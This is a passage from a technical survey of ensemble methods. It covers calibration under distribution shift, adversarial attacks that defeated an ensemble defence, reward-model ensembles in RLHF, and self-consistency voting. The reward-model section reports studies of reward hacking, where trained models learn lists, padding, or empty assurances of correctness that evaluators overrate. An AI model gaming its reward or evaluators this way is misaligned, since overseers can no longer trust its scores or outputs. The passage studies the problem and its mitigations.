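Calibration worsened for all the methods as the distortion increased, but least for ensembles. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar and mildly distorted images but lost much of its advantage under heavier distortion, because a temperature that suits familiar images is too low for badly distorted ones. Ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ones.

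Ensembles did not always do better. On online ad-click data, the ensemble's median calibration error was 0.100, slightly higher than a single network's 0.097. On handwritten digits, a method that learns a probability distribution for each weight handled shift better than ensembles did, though Ovadia and colleagues struggled to make it work on larger tasks.

### Would one larger network do as well?

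These results made deep ensembles a standard choice where safety matters. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested a natural explanation for the results and found little support for it. The explanation is that members should agree on inputs like those they trained on and disagree elsewhere, which would give an ensemble a warning signal that no single network has.

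Abe and colleagues first examined uncertainty, using ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. As expected, the members disagreed more on shifted test sets than on familiar ones. But each member was also less certain on the shifted sets. The researchers therefore compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, and the difference in disagreement almost disappeared. It was never more than a few percentage points and often wasn't statistically significant.

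Suppose the ensemble's members disagree by 0.1 on images where each is 60 per cent confident, and by 0.01 on images where each is 95 per cent confident, whether or not the images are familiar. Disagreement will still be higher on a shifted test set, because the members are uncertain about more of its images. But a drop in a single network's confidence would reveal the shift about as well.

The control can detect a real effect. Abe and colleagues applied it to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training data. They fitted the model to points between 0 and 5 and tested it between −5 and 5. Even after they controlled for noise in the data, the model's predictions varied much more outside the training range than inside it.

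To measure robustness, they used the lines described earlier, which predict a model's accuracy on a shifted test set from its accuracy on the original one. They drew these lines from 137 single models trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet, then checked where ensembles of four models fell relative to them. An ensemble was more accurate than its members on both test sets, but it lay on the same line as the single models, so it had no effective robustness. Ensembles that combined four models of different designs but similar accuracy did no better. This agrees with what Nguyen and colleagues found when they averaged CLIP models trained on different sources.

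Abe and colleagues repeated the test with measures of how good the probabilities are, including calibration, and got the same result. They could not use expected calibration error, because a single model's score on familiar images only weakly predicted its score on shifted ones, so they used a related measure that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Their calibration result therefore does not directly cover expected calibration error, which Ovadia and colleagues had reported.

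The last part of their case compares an ensemble with one larger network using the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, where the correct class is 1 and the others are 0. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the spread of the members' predictions exactly equals the improvement from averaging. If this spread reflected something that only ensembles have, it should be large on different images from those where a larger network helps.

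An ensemble of four copies of a small network and a single much wider network had nearly identical Brier scores, about 0.084 on familiar images and 0.210 on a shifted set. Their improvements over one small network also tended to be large on the same images, with a correlation across images of 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the shifted one. Two ensembles of equal quality would have shown about the same correlation.

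Ovadia and colleagues had also tried larger networks, but doubling the number of filters (the pattern detectors in an image network) did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium or heavy distortion. They concluded that ensembles were not better simply because they had more capacity. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' claim that a single network that matches an ensemble on familiar data will also match it on shifted data, because they do not claim that every larger network will match an ensemble. They concede that training one that does is "not always straightforward", and they still regard ensembles as a reliable way to improve a model.

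Their results may also be specific to neural networks that classify images. In the house-price task, Blørstad and colleagues left the most extreme values of two important variables out of the training data and included them in the test. The ensemble's disagreement, measured as a variance, rose from 0.001 to 0.386, while the members' own uncertainty estimates rose only from 0.010 to 0.031. Most of the increase therefore came from disagreement, though, unlike Abe and colleagues, the team did not compare cases with equal member uncertainty. In a similar test on predicting the progress of diabetes, neither figure changed much.

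### Eight tasks with real shifts

Artificial blur is a poor substitute for the changes in data that a system encounters in use. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used eight tasks in which the shift was real, or at least arose from real differences between images. The test images included mammograms from scanners not used in training, chest X-rays from another hospital system, eye photographs from other countries, tissue slides with different staining, and wildlife camera pictures from new places. They trained 420 models. For each task, they drew random sets of three trained models, which could have different designs, and averaged their predictions.

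The ensembles were better calibrated than their members under shift, whichever calibration method the team applied. The best results came from ensembles of classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models such as CLIP. Even before ensembling, these classifiers were much better calibrated than ones trained from scratch, and after further tests the team attributed this to the pretraining rather than the models' size. Broad training data and ensembling therefore each improved calibration, and combining them improved it further.

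This is consistent with Abe and colleagues' findings, because the two teams used different baselines. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ensembles with their own members, while Abe and colleagues compared them with single models that did equally well on familiar data. If three networks each have an error rate of 20 per cent on familiar data and their ensemble has 17 per cent, the ensemble will probably also do better than its members on a new hospital's images. But a single network with an error rate of 17 per cent would probably do about as well as the ensemble on those images.

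A hospital that already has three trained classifiers can improve its predictions by averaging their outputs, without any further training. A developer that has not yet used its computing budget should also consider one larger network, or a better pretrained one, as alternatives to an ensemble. Neither should assume that an ensemble solves the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave lower calibration errors under shift than applying it once to the average. On familiar images, however, scaling the average gave lower errors in five of the eight tasks.

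A likely reason is that averaging calibrated models makes the ensemble underconfident. The ensemble's confidence, meaning the highest probability in its averaged prediction, can't exceed the average of its members' confidences. If three calibrated members are each right 80 per cent of the time, their average confidence is 80 per cent, so the ensemble's average confidence is at most 80 per cent. If averaging raises accuracy to 84 per cent, the ensemble is underconfident by at least 4 points. Calibrating the average on familiar images removes this underconfidence, which helps as long as the images stay familiar. On unfamiliar images, networks tend to be overconfident, and the underconfidence from averaging helps offset that. A developer who expects conditions to change should therefore calibrate the members before averaging them, and accept slightly worse calibration on familiar images.

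Adding a few unrelated texture images, labelled as equally likely to belong to any class, to the calibration data made single models better calibrated under distribution shift. In ensembles it often made calibration worse, perhaps because it further lowered the confidence of predictions that averaging had already made less confident.

### When the members share almost everything

Averaging helps less when developers use fewer resources to train each network. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) studied satellite image classifiers built on 16 networks, 15 of them pretrained. They left each network unchanged and trained only an added final layer, as developers in that field often do. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 per cent. Calibration error exceeded 0.2 for all but one of the 16, compared with an average below 0.04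 on clear images.

Ensembles of five final layers could not make up for this. All five members received the same description of the image from the same network, so if cloud corrupted that description, the error affected all five. Different random starting weights also add little variety to a single layer of this kind, because its training has essentially one best solution and every starting point leads towards it. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted that bagging is the better source of variety for such models.

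### Images altered on purpose

Deliberate attacks are harder to withstand than bad weather because the attacker looks for inputs on which the system fails. An adversarial image is one that someone has changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, to make a classifier get it wrong. An ensemble might be a defence, since the attacker has to fool several predictors at once.

In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, one of the inventors of deep ensembles, proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". It feeds a single network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's internal layers. The defence did well against a standard set of attacks. It also needed little compute, since it used only one network and no training on adversarial images.

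In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the released version with attacks adapted to it. Both sets of attacks could change each colour value in the image by at most about 3 per cent of its range.

| Test | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| Standard attacks | 61.8% | 47.9% |
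| Attacks adapted to the defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes. The figures come from only 100 images per collection, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The defence's random noise and its way of combining predictions had made the network's weaknesses harder for standard attacks to find, but had not removed them. Fort discovered that an earlier version of the re-evaluation had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times too large. The figures here are the corrected ones.

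Zhang and colleagues point out that nearly all defences of this kind have failed in the same way, except those that train the network on adversarial images. Their evidence shows that a test designed for ordinary networks can greatly overstate the security of an ensemble. It comes from one defence whose predictors all belong to a single network, so separately trained members might not fail as badly. Developers who rely on an ensemble for protection need to test it against attackers who know how it combines its predictions.

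## Scoring a model's outputs with several reward models

Training can exploit a model's weaknesses much as an attacker does, without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning from human preferences, a reward model trained to predict which replies people prefer usually scores each output. Reward models make mistakes, and training reinforces high-scoring outputs whether or not they deserve their scores. The language model may therefore drift towards outputs that the reward model overrates, so the score keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

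A reward model gives each reply a number *r*. Developers usually train it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, labelled to show which one people preferred. They treat the chance that someone prefers reply *a* to reply *b* as

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}$$

so a one-point lead means a 73 per cent chance.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* replies and the software returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training uses the scores to adjust the language model's weights, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A larger *n* or a weaker penalty means stronger optimisation, which is more likely to produce replies that score well only because of the scorer's mistakes.

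### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble should help if its members overrate different outputs. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for combining the scores *R*₁ to *R<sub>k</sub>* of *k* reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i$$

$$R_{\text{lowest}} = \min_i R_i$$

$$R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2$$

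The last rule subtracts the spread of the scores, multiplied by a number λ that the developer chooses.

Suppose three reward models score replies to the woman's question about ibuprofen. Reply A tells her to ask a pharmacist first. Reply B tells her to go ahead, in a style that one reward model overrates. Reply C also tells her to go ahead, but in a confident numbered list that all three overrate. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

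| Reply | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Penalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: ask first | 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | 6 | 6.7 |
| B: fools one | 4, 5, 15 | 8.0 | 4 | −4.3 |
| C: fools all | 9, 9, 10 | 9.3 | 9 | 9.2 |

B beats A on the third reward model's score alone, and also on the mean, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. A beats B on the lowest score and the penalised score. If the third reward model had given B a 9, B's mean would have been 6, and A would have won on the mean too. C beats A under every rule. C's scores are also closer together than A's, so checking for disagreement between the reward models would not flag it.

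The two cautious rules need scores on a common scale. The preference formula uses only the differences between scores, so one reward model could score every reply 5 points higher than another does and fit the data equally well. Its score would then almost never be the lowest. To address this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the scores for each pair of replies towards zero.

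### Simulated preferences and real ones

Researchers need some measure of true quality to detect reward hacking. Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges, a design that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had introduced. This model labelled the training pairs for much smaller reward models and later scored the outputs they selected. Each ensemble consisted of five of these smaller models, which shared a pretrained model and training data and differed only in their random seeds. In some experiments, the team reversed a quarter of the labels to match the approximate rate at which people disagree with each other.

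When reward models of 44 million parameters chose among as many as 12,500 replies, ensembles reached a true score up to about 30 per cent higher than single reward models. With the noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75 per cent. Overoptimisation did not occur with the two cautious rules in this test, but it did with the mean when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the results considerably worse.

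Label noise may explain much of the benefit. *Reusing Embeddings* (2025), which repeated this kind of experiment with 12,000 small models, reports that ensembles helped less when fewer than 5 per cent of the labels were wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached more negative conclusions using preferences from real people. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting weights and the sample of text they learned from. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, to compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

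Reward models with nearly the same accuracy on pairs like those in their training data often preferred different outputs. When two of the largest each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 57 per cent of the time if they had the same pretraining and 40 per cent if they did not. Ensembles also worked better when their members had different pretraining. When such an ensemble chose among 64 summaries, a still larger reward model rated its choice above the original model's output 90.0 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for single reward models.

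All the reward models in an ensemble shared some errors, even when their pretraining varied. After training against an ensemble, about half of an assistant's replies contained lists, compared with roughly 8 per cent of the replies in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward models scored factual consistency, summaries became shorter and gave fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes outputs so far from the preference data that all the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

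Their measurements may even make the ensembles look better than they are. The judge, a larger reward model, was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. PaLM 2, a Google model that had not been trained on those data, detected more reward hacking.

### Five small reward models or one large one

A developer with the resources for five reward models could instead use one larger one. Eisenstein and colleagues' detailed results for summaries allow a rough comparison of these options, though the study did not set out to make one. The ensembles here use the mean of their members' scores, and the last column gives the judge's average score after reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty.

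| Reward models | Total parameters | Win rate, best of 64 | Score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five of 220 million, varied pretraining | 1.1 billion | 72.1% | −0.82 |
| One of 770 million | 0.8 billion | 79.2% | 1.43 |
| Five of 770 million, shared pretraining | 3.9 billion | 81.4% | 1.56 |
| Five of 770 million, varied pretraining | 3.9 billion | 85.0% | 2.04 |
| One of 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3% | 1.73 |

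Among the smaller models, the single larger reward model was far better than the ensemble, although it had fewer parameters than the ensemble's members combined. The smallest ensemble was also still open to reward hacking, since it scored −0.34 with a stronger penalty. At the next size, an ensemble with varied pretraining matched the larger model in best-of-64 sampling and did better in reinforcement learning, while an ensemble with shared pretraining did worse than the larger model in both. Most developers can afford only the ensemble with shared pretraining, because fine-tuning an existing model five times is much cheaper than pretraining five models.

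*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) predicts a similar reversal. Its fitted curves imply that, for any two ensemble sizes, including a single model, the larger ensemble performs better on the same budget beyond some scale. However, the paper measures how well models predict text, whereas a reward model has to score outputs that training has selected for fooling it.

A larger or more accurate scorer does not eliminate overoptimisation either. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found it at every size of reward model they tried. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites evidence that language models still learn to exploit the more accurate models that check mathematical answers. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles improved results at every size they tested, so developers with enough money can use larger reward models and also combine several of them.

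### Averaging the weights instead of the scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, short for Weight Averaged Reward Models, avoid the cost of running a whole ensemble by combining the models themselves. They fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model with different learning rates, data orders and starting checkpoints. They then average each weight across the *M* copies:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

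The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than one copy. Copies of one pretrained model stay similar enough that the averaged model is usually at least as accurate as the copies are on average. Averaging would not work for networks trained separately from scratch.

A language model trained with the averaged weights of six reward models beat one trained with the best single reward model 79.4 per cent of the time. The same language model that had supplied the training labels judged the comparison. Averaging ten reward models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the peak quality. Weight averaging also did better than an ordinary ensemble, although the team limited the ensemble to two models to save computation.

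Ramé and colleagues explain the advantage with a simplified model. An ordinary ensemble relies on a feature in proportion to *p*, the probability that a training run learns it, and a weight average in proportion to *p*². A feature that 90 per cent of runs learn therefore counts 4.5 times as much in an ensemble as one that 20 per cent learn, and about 20 times as much in a weight average, so weight averaging suppresses the quirks of individual runs, such as memorised labelling errors. But a feature that every run learns keeps its full influence. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if all the reward models favour long summaries, their average probably will too.

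Eisenstein and colleagues got their best ensembles from models with different pretraining, which weight averaging can't combine. Averaging also leaves a single model, so there is no disagreement between models to penalise. Two proposals try to recover that signal of uncertainty from a single reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) has the reward model give a range, so that training can put less weight on scores with wide ranges.

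Other researchers have tried different ways to save computing resources. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three separate final layers worked about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) expands a reward model into several specialised parts and then merges them. But merging does not always work, even between closely related models. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) tried merging a reward model for images with the model it had started from, but no mixture predicted preferences better than the reward model alone. The mixtures also did worse at image understanding than a straight line between the two models' scores would suggest.

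### What happens when optimisation continues

Recent work helps explain why a modest gain can disappear under stronger optimisation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studied best-of-*K* sampling with the mean score. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the scorers do not overrate all replies to a prompt equally, the chosen reply's score exceeds its true quality on average by at most

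$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

where *v* is the variance of the ensemble's mean error, which equals a single member's variance divided by the effective number of members. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited ensemble only halves *v*. Squaring *K* doubles log *K* and cancels the gain. An unlimited ensemble choosing among 4,096 replies then has the same limit as one reward model choosing among 64.

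Afrin and Shihab also tested five scoring models on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each by a small language model. At least one attempt was correct for about 37 per cent of the problems. The best single scorer selected a correct attempt for 7.5 per cent of the problems and the mean of all five for 10.0 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The ensemble did beat the average single scorer, by 2.8 percentage points. No other rule for combining the scores was clearly better than the mean. In another test, four scorers were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones.

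Greater variety can still make reward models more accurate. In *BaseReward* (2025), adding a text-only model to an ensemble of models that handle both text and images raised the ensemble's average score on text benchmarks from 80.7 to 82.7. These benchmarks only test choices between existing replies, so they don't measure how well the ensemble resists a model that is learning to exploit its scores.

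*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) examined training in several rounds, with a new reward model in each. Averaging the reward models gave no significant improvement over using only the latest one. Using larger reward models improved the ensembles, but they still only approached the results of pooling the preference data from all rounds.

Varying the developer did not solve the problem either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics, with a reward based on how likely an evaluator was to call each answer correct. When the model evaluated its own answers, its accuracy rose from about 30 to over 90 per cent. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to add empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this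 is the correct answer".

The team then added models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral and averaged the judgements of all four evaluators. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model being trained found stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

Afrin and Shihab proved that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the scorers share. Detecting such an error takes outside information, though a little may be enough. When Rentschler and Roberts went back to a single evaluator and gave it the correct answers for 10 per cent of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable, and it declined only slightly when they gave it 1 per cent.

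## Asking one model many times and taking the commonest answer

Choosing among a model's outputs with reward models takes trained scorers. Self-consistency does without them and lets the outputs vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, set out the procedure:

1. Ask the model to reason before it answers, for instance by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.
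2. Draw *N* replies at a temperature above zero. Wang and colleagues drew 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply, such as the number after "The answer is", and ignore the reasoning.
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

The usual alternative was greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. But the most likely first step doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts its solution in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and that the first way leads to a wrong answer while the other two lead to the right one. Greedy decoding always takes the first way, so it gets the wrong answer. The right answer has a total probability of 0.6, so it will almost certainly be the most common answer if the model is sampled enough times.

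In one of the 2022 examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM model subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first working out that the second stop was at mile 45.

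The method used to extract the final answer from each reply can affect the result more than the voting does. In *Which Answers Agree?*, Gui, Chen and Shen (2026) extracted answers from the same stored replies of a small mathematics model in two ways. With software that could parse mathematical expressions, voting was right 54.9 per cent of the time. With a simpler rule that kept only the last boxed expression, 36.5 per cent of the replies had no usable answer, and accuracy fell to 37.4 per cent.

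### The gains in 2022 and since

Voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and from 35.8 to 48.3 per cent on AQuA, which consists of algebra questions. On a harder set of school science questions, its accuracy rose only from 85.2 to 88.7 per cent. The smallest of the four kinds of model Wang and colleagues tested, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1 to 7.3 per cent on GSM8K, because a model that is rarely right produces few correct answers to vote for. Five or ten samples usually gave most of the benefit.

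Stronger models make fewer errors for repeated sampling to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports gains of under 2 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using about 20 times as many tokens. One of the models became less accurate after 15 samples. The paper attributes these results to redundancy, because a model that already solves most problems writes nearly the same solution each time, but this would explain a lack of improvement better than a decline.

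*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared strong and weak models on the American law-school admission test. On 1,037 practice questions, a vote among five samples corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answers wrong. On a separate official test of 77 questions, the leading models of 2025 mostly repeated their few errors in all five samples, so voting could not correct those errors. Small models gained more on the practice questions, between 3.9 and 4.9 percentage points, but voting also made many of their correct answers wrong. For one model with 7 billion parameters, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong.

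### Temperature and prompts as sources of difference

Voting can help only if the samples differ, and the simplest way to make them differ is to adjust the temperature. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the temperature in steps of 0.1. As it rose, single samples became less accurate, but a vote among enough samples became more accurate, often peaking near a temperature of 1. With fewer samples, the best temperature was lower.

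They explain that a vote estimates which final answer the model is most likely to give. As the number of samples grows, that answer becomes more and more certain to win, whether it is right or wrong. A higher temperature can make the right answer the most likely one, but it also spreads out the probabilities, so the leading answer has a smaller lead that takes more samples to detect. In the earlier yes-or-no example, five samples gave 84 per cent accuracy when the right answer had a probability of 0.7. If the probability is 0.55, the same accuracy takes nearly 100 samples.

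Li and colleagues used this to adjust the temperature during sampling, lowering it when the top two answers were close and raising it when one was far ahead. For a small Qwen model on a test called MATH, with 40 samples per problem, this raised average accuracy across ten starting temperatures from 36.5 to 38.7 per cent. At the best starting temperature, accuracy rose only from 40.8 to 41.0 per cent, so most of the benefit came from compensating for poorly chosen starting temperatures.

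Developers can also vary the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this with LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 17.1 per cent on GSM8K with greedy decoding. Voting across 40 orderings of the prompt's worked examples, each with greedy decoding, raised the score to 19.2 per cent, and voting across 40 samples from one prompt raised it to 27.7 per cent.

Varying the prompts between attempts made little difference in *Model Capability Dominates* by Nitarach (2026). OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each of the 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems in a competition. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the vote solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs. Nitarach then gave some of the attempts prompts that recommended other strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. Three such mixtures solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. Nitarach concludes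 that more varied prompts make performance worse, but each mixture ran only once, and runs with the original prompt scored anywhere from 34 to 42, so the results are equally consistent with no effect. Replacing the model with a smaller one, by contrast, lowered the average to 31.0.

The mixtures didn't help, probably for two reasons. Sampling at a temperature of 1 already produced varied solutions, and each of the other strategies tended to score slightly lower when used on its own for all eight attempts (37, 39 and 36). Any gain from variety would have had to make up for that loss.

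Replies can also vary widely but share the same mistakes. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), a language model searched 100 tables for faulty entries. The samples flagged noticeably different sets of cells, but the vote scored below the samples' average on 62 of the tables. Tables with more varied samples gained no more from voting than the others. At temperature 0.7, the model still missed the faulty cells it had missed at temperature zero.

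### Three right answers out of eight

The correct answer can be the most common one even when most replies are wrong, if the wrong replies differ from one another. Suppose three of eight replies are correct. The correct answer wins if the other five split into groups of two, two and one, but loses if all five give the same wrong answer.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong replies drawn at random give the same answer. If *n* replies are wrong and *n<sub>a</sub>* of them give the wrong answer *a*, the index is

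$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is (5 × 4)/(5 × 4) = 1 for five identical errors and (2 + 2 + 0)/20 = 0.2 for errors split 2, 2 and 1. The table shows how the index relates to the outcome when three of the eight replies are right.

| How the five wrong replies split | Collision index | Result of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.0 | Wrong |
| 4, 1 | 0.6 | Wrong |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.3 | Tie |
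| 2, 2, 1 | 0.2 | Right |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | Right |

Gui and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which eight of 20 stored replies are right and a developer draws nine at random. The most common answer among the nine is right 20.5 per cent of the time if all the wrong replies agree, and 97.8 per cent if they all differ. A developer who records only whether each reply was right therefore can't tell how well voting would work.

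A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so errors can't be spread across several. If the woman asks whether she can take ibuprofen with lisinopril and the assistant can only answer "go ahead" or "check first", the index is always 1. Condorcet's requirement then applies, so each reply must be more likely right than wrong.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more

Developers train many current models to write out long reasoning before they answer. Comparing such a model with an older one can't show how the reasoning affects errors, because the two also differ in size, data and training. Althoubi avoided this problem with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba that can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights.

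The study took eight samples per problem from each of eight model configurations, which gave 74,944 samples across 1,171 problems. Four of the configurations were two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off, and the table gives the average collision index for these four. MATH-500, AIME and AMC are mathematics tests with open answers, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests with four and ten options respectively.

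| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning than without it. Even without reasoning, they matched far more often on GPQA Diamond than expected by chance. Random picks among three wrong options would give an index of about 0.33.

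Several of the differences are too uncertain to mean much individually, but all ten point the same way, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The index covers only problems the model got wrong at least twice. With reasoning, fewer problems qualify, and these are presumably harder, which could explain the differences. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and the other nine gave the same result.

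The experiment doesn't show why this happens. Perhaps reasoning removes careless slips, which scatter, and leaves misunderstandings, which repeat.

### Why the benefit of voting hardly changed

Voting should help reasoning models less if reasoning makes their errors coincide, but a vote among eight samples removed about the same share of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3's errors on MATH-500 with reasoning on as with it off. With reasoning off, voting raised accuracy from 84.4 to 89.4 per cent, removing 32 per cent of errors. With reasoning on, it raised accuracy from 94.8 to 96.4 per cent, removing 31 per cent. The gain in accuracy was smaller with reasoning on because there were far fewer errors to remove.

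Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide more often, which hurts the vote on problems where most samples are wrong, but it also makes such problems rarer. Averaged over the ten comparisons, three or fewer of the eight samples were right on 36.9 per cent of problems with reasoning off and on 13.6 per cent with it on. When five or more samples are right, the vote is right even if all the wrong answers are the same.

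Althoubi also looked at problems where one to three of the eight samples were right, so the vote could depend on how the errors were spread. Across all the models, voting gave the right answer to 14.4 per cent of these problems without reasoning and 9.8 per cent with it. We would expect this difference if reasoning concentrates errors on fewer wrong answers, but reasoning models produced so few such problems that the difference could be due to chance.

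Reasoning was also a better use of computing power than voting. On MATH-500, the smaller Qwen3 used about 9,600 tokens to produce eight answers without reasoning, and the most common answer was right 89.4 per cent of the time. A single answer with reasoning took about 5,250 tokens and was right 94.8 per cent of the time.

### Giving confident answers more weight

A natural improvement would be to give some votes more weight than others. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) describes the usual method, which adds up the model's confidence in the replies that give each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If two replies with a confidence of 0.9 give one answer and three with a confidence of 0.5 give another, the first answer wins by 1.8 to 1.5.

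Wang and colleagues had already tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the reply, adjusted for length. The weights made little difference because the probabilities were similar. PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K was 74.1 per cent with them and 74.4 per cent without. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) also found that probability weights often did worse than a plain vote.

Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight model configurations and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all. None was significantly better than the plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Even before the correction, only five were significant at the usual threshold, fewer than would be expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5 per cent of the time. In the roughly 1,000 cases where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3 per cent of the time.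 The weights may therefore have helped slightly, but because the votes differed so rarely, the gain in overall accuracy was only about 0.2 percentage points.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) offers evidence about why a model's confidence in its final answer letter is so uninformative. The study measured how strongly a small Qwen model preferred its chosen option over the next best when it wrote the letter. Even in samples that contradicted the majority, the median odds were over 700 million to one. The reasoning before the letter had apparently already determined the choice, so the model was nearly certain of whatever letter followed. Across different questions, right answers had very high odds slightly more often than wrong ones. Bahuguna could detect no such difference between right and wrong answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for voting.

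These results don't rule out every use of confidence. Althoubi tested only weighting votes by confidence, whereas *Deep Think with Confidence* also discards the least confident replies before voting. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained to produce useful confidence scores gained more from weighted voting than two models trained in other ways. One of those two had nearly the same accuracy as the first model when each gave a single answer.

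### Worse on most questions, better on average

Bahuguna's main experiment tested whether voting is at least harmless. Two small models that don't reason at length, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions in GPQA Diamond at least 64 times. For each question, Bahuguna compared the chance that a single answer is right with the chance that a vote among 64 answers is right. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 65.7 per cent for Llama.

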